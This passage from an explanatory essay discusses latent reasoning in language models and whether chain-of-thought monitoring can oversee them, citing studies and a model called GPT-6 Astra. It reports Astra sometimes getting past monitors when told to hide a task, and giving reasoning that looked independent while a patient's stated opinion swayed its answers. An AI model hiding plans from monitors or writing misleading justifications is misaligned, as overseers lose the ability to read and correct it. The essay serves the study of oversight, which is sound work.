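One proposal for lengthening the chain without writing is to feed the last layer's activations back in as the next input, much as MuZero feeds a latent state back into g. If nobody can read these states, the opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports probe results suggesting that such states can represent several lines of reasoning at once, which would make them more like a tree than written text is.

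A model doesn't necessarily use a longer chain for reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that changing the latent states of COCONUT, a method of this kind, had little effect on its answers. They also found that it did well on two benchmarks by exploiting regularities in the data. The researchers conclude that the latent states act as placeholders.

A model's measured opaque depth depends heavily on whether people can read its intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma writes many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the states between rounds are unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they are readable.

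This question also applies to a widely used model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Part of its network is a loop, in which a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes a token. This is similar to the Sokoban agent's repeated ticks. Safety researchers quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the loop to keep the model's reasoning legible.

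### What models can solve without writing

A network's depth limits what a model can compute in one pass, and tests show how much it achieves within that limit. The UK AI Security Institute had models answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It measured each model's time horizon, the human working time for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports time horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

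The loop may explain part of this jump, since it runs each token through more layers, but the test can't separate the effect of the loop from that of better training. A network can also improve at a fixed depth. A language model may learn shortcuts for problems it once had to work through in writing, just as MuZero's prior learns from the results of searches.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that inserting the same irrelevant tokens into every question can raise a model's accuracy. Which tokens help most differs from model to model. Because the tokens are fixed in advance, they carry no result back to the first layer and can't lengthen the chain of sequential computation. They give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, much like widening a search tree.

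### Reading the reasoning in order to oversee it

Companies monitor written reasoning for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The main reason to expect this to work is that an ordinary transformer can carry out a long serial calculation only by passing intermediate results through its text, so it has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations.

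In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored written reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models at the time scored high on both.

But "hard enough" means too hard for one pass, and Astra's time horizon suggests that models can now do much harder tasks in one pass than they once could. A harmful plan that fits into one pass may not appear in the text. The argument also assumes that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think they usually do, because models learn to write from human text. They add that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning for being useful, so a great deal more of this training could make the text less readable.

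OpenAI tested Astra by having a second model read its reasoning and answer questions about what it had done. The reader did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out what the reader needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote equally long reasoning. The gap remained on a set of health questions, where a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

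Astra also has more control over what it writes. When the UK institute asked for reasoning that obeyed a constraint, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes got past the monitors, but not when the hidden task was a mathematics problem that required written reasoning.

That exception supports the argument of Korbak and colleagues for hard problems, while the other results show how much models can do on easier ones without writing it out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought as "progressively diminishing", Tech Brew reported. A short or empty chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing important happened, unless the task is well beyond what the model can do in one pass. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's actions along with its reasoning,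 and is looking into monitors that read the activations directly. Those monitors would have to find plans inside a much larger network than Leela or the Sokoban agent, without the squares of a board to show where to look.
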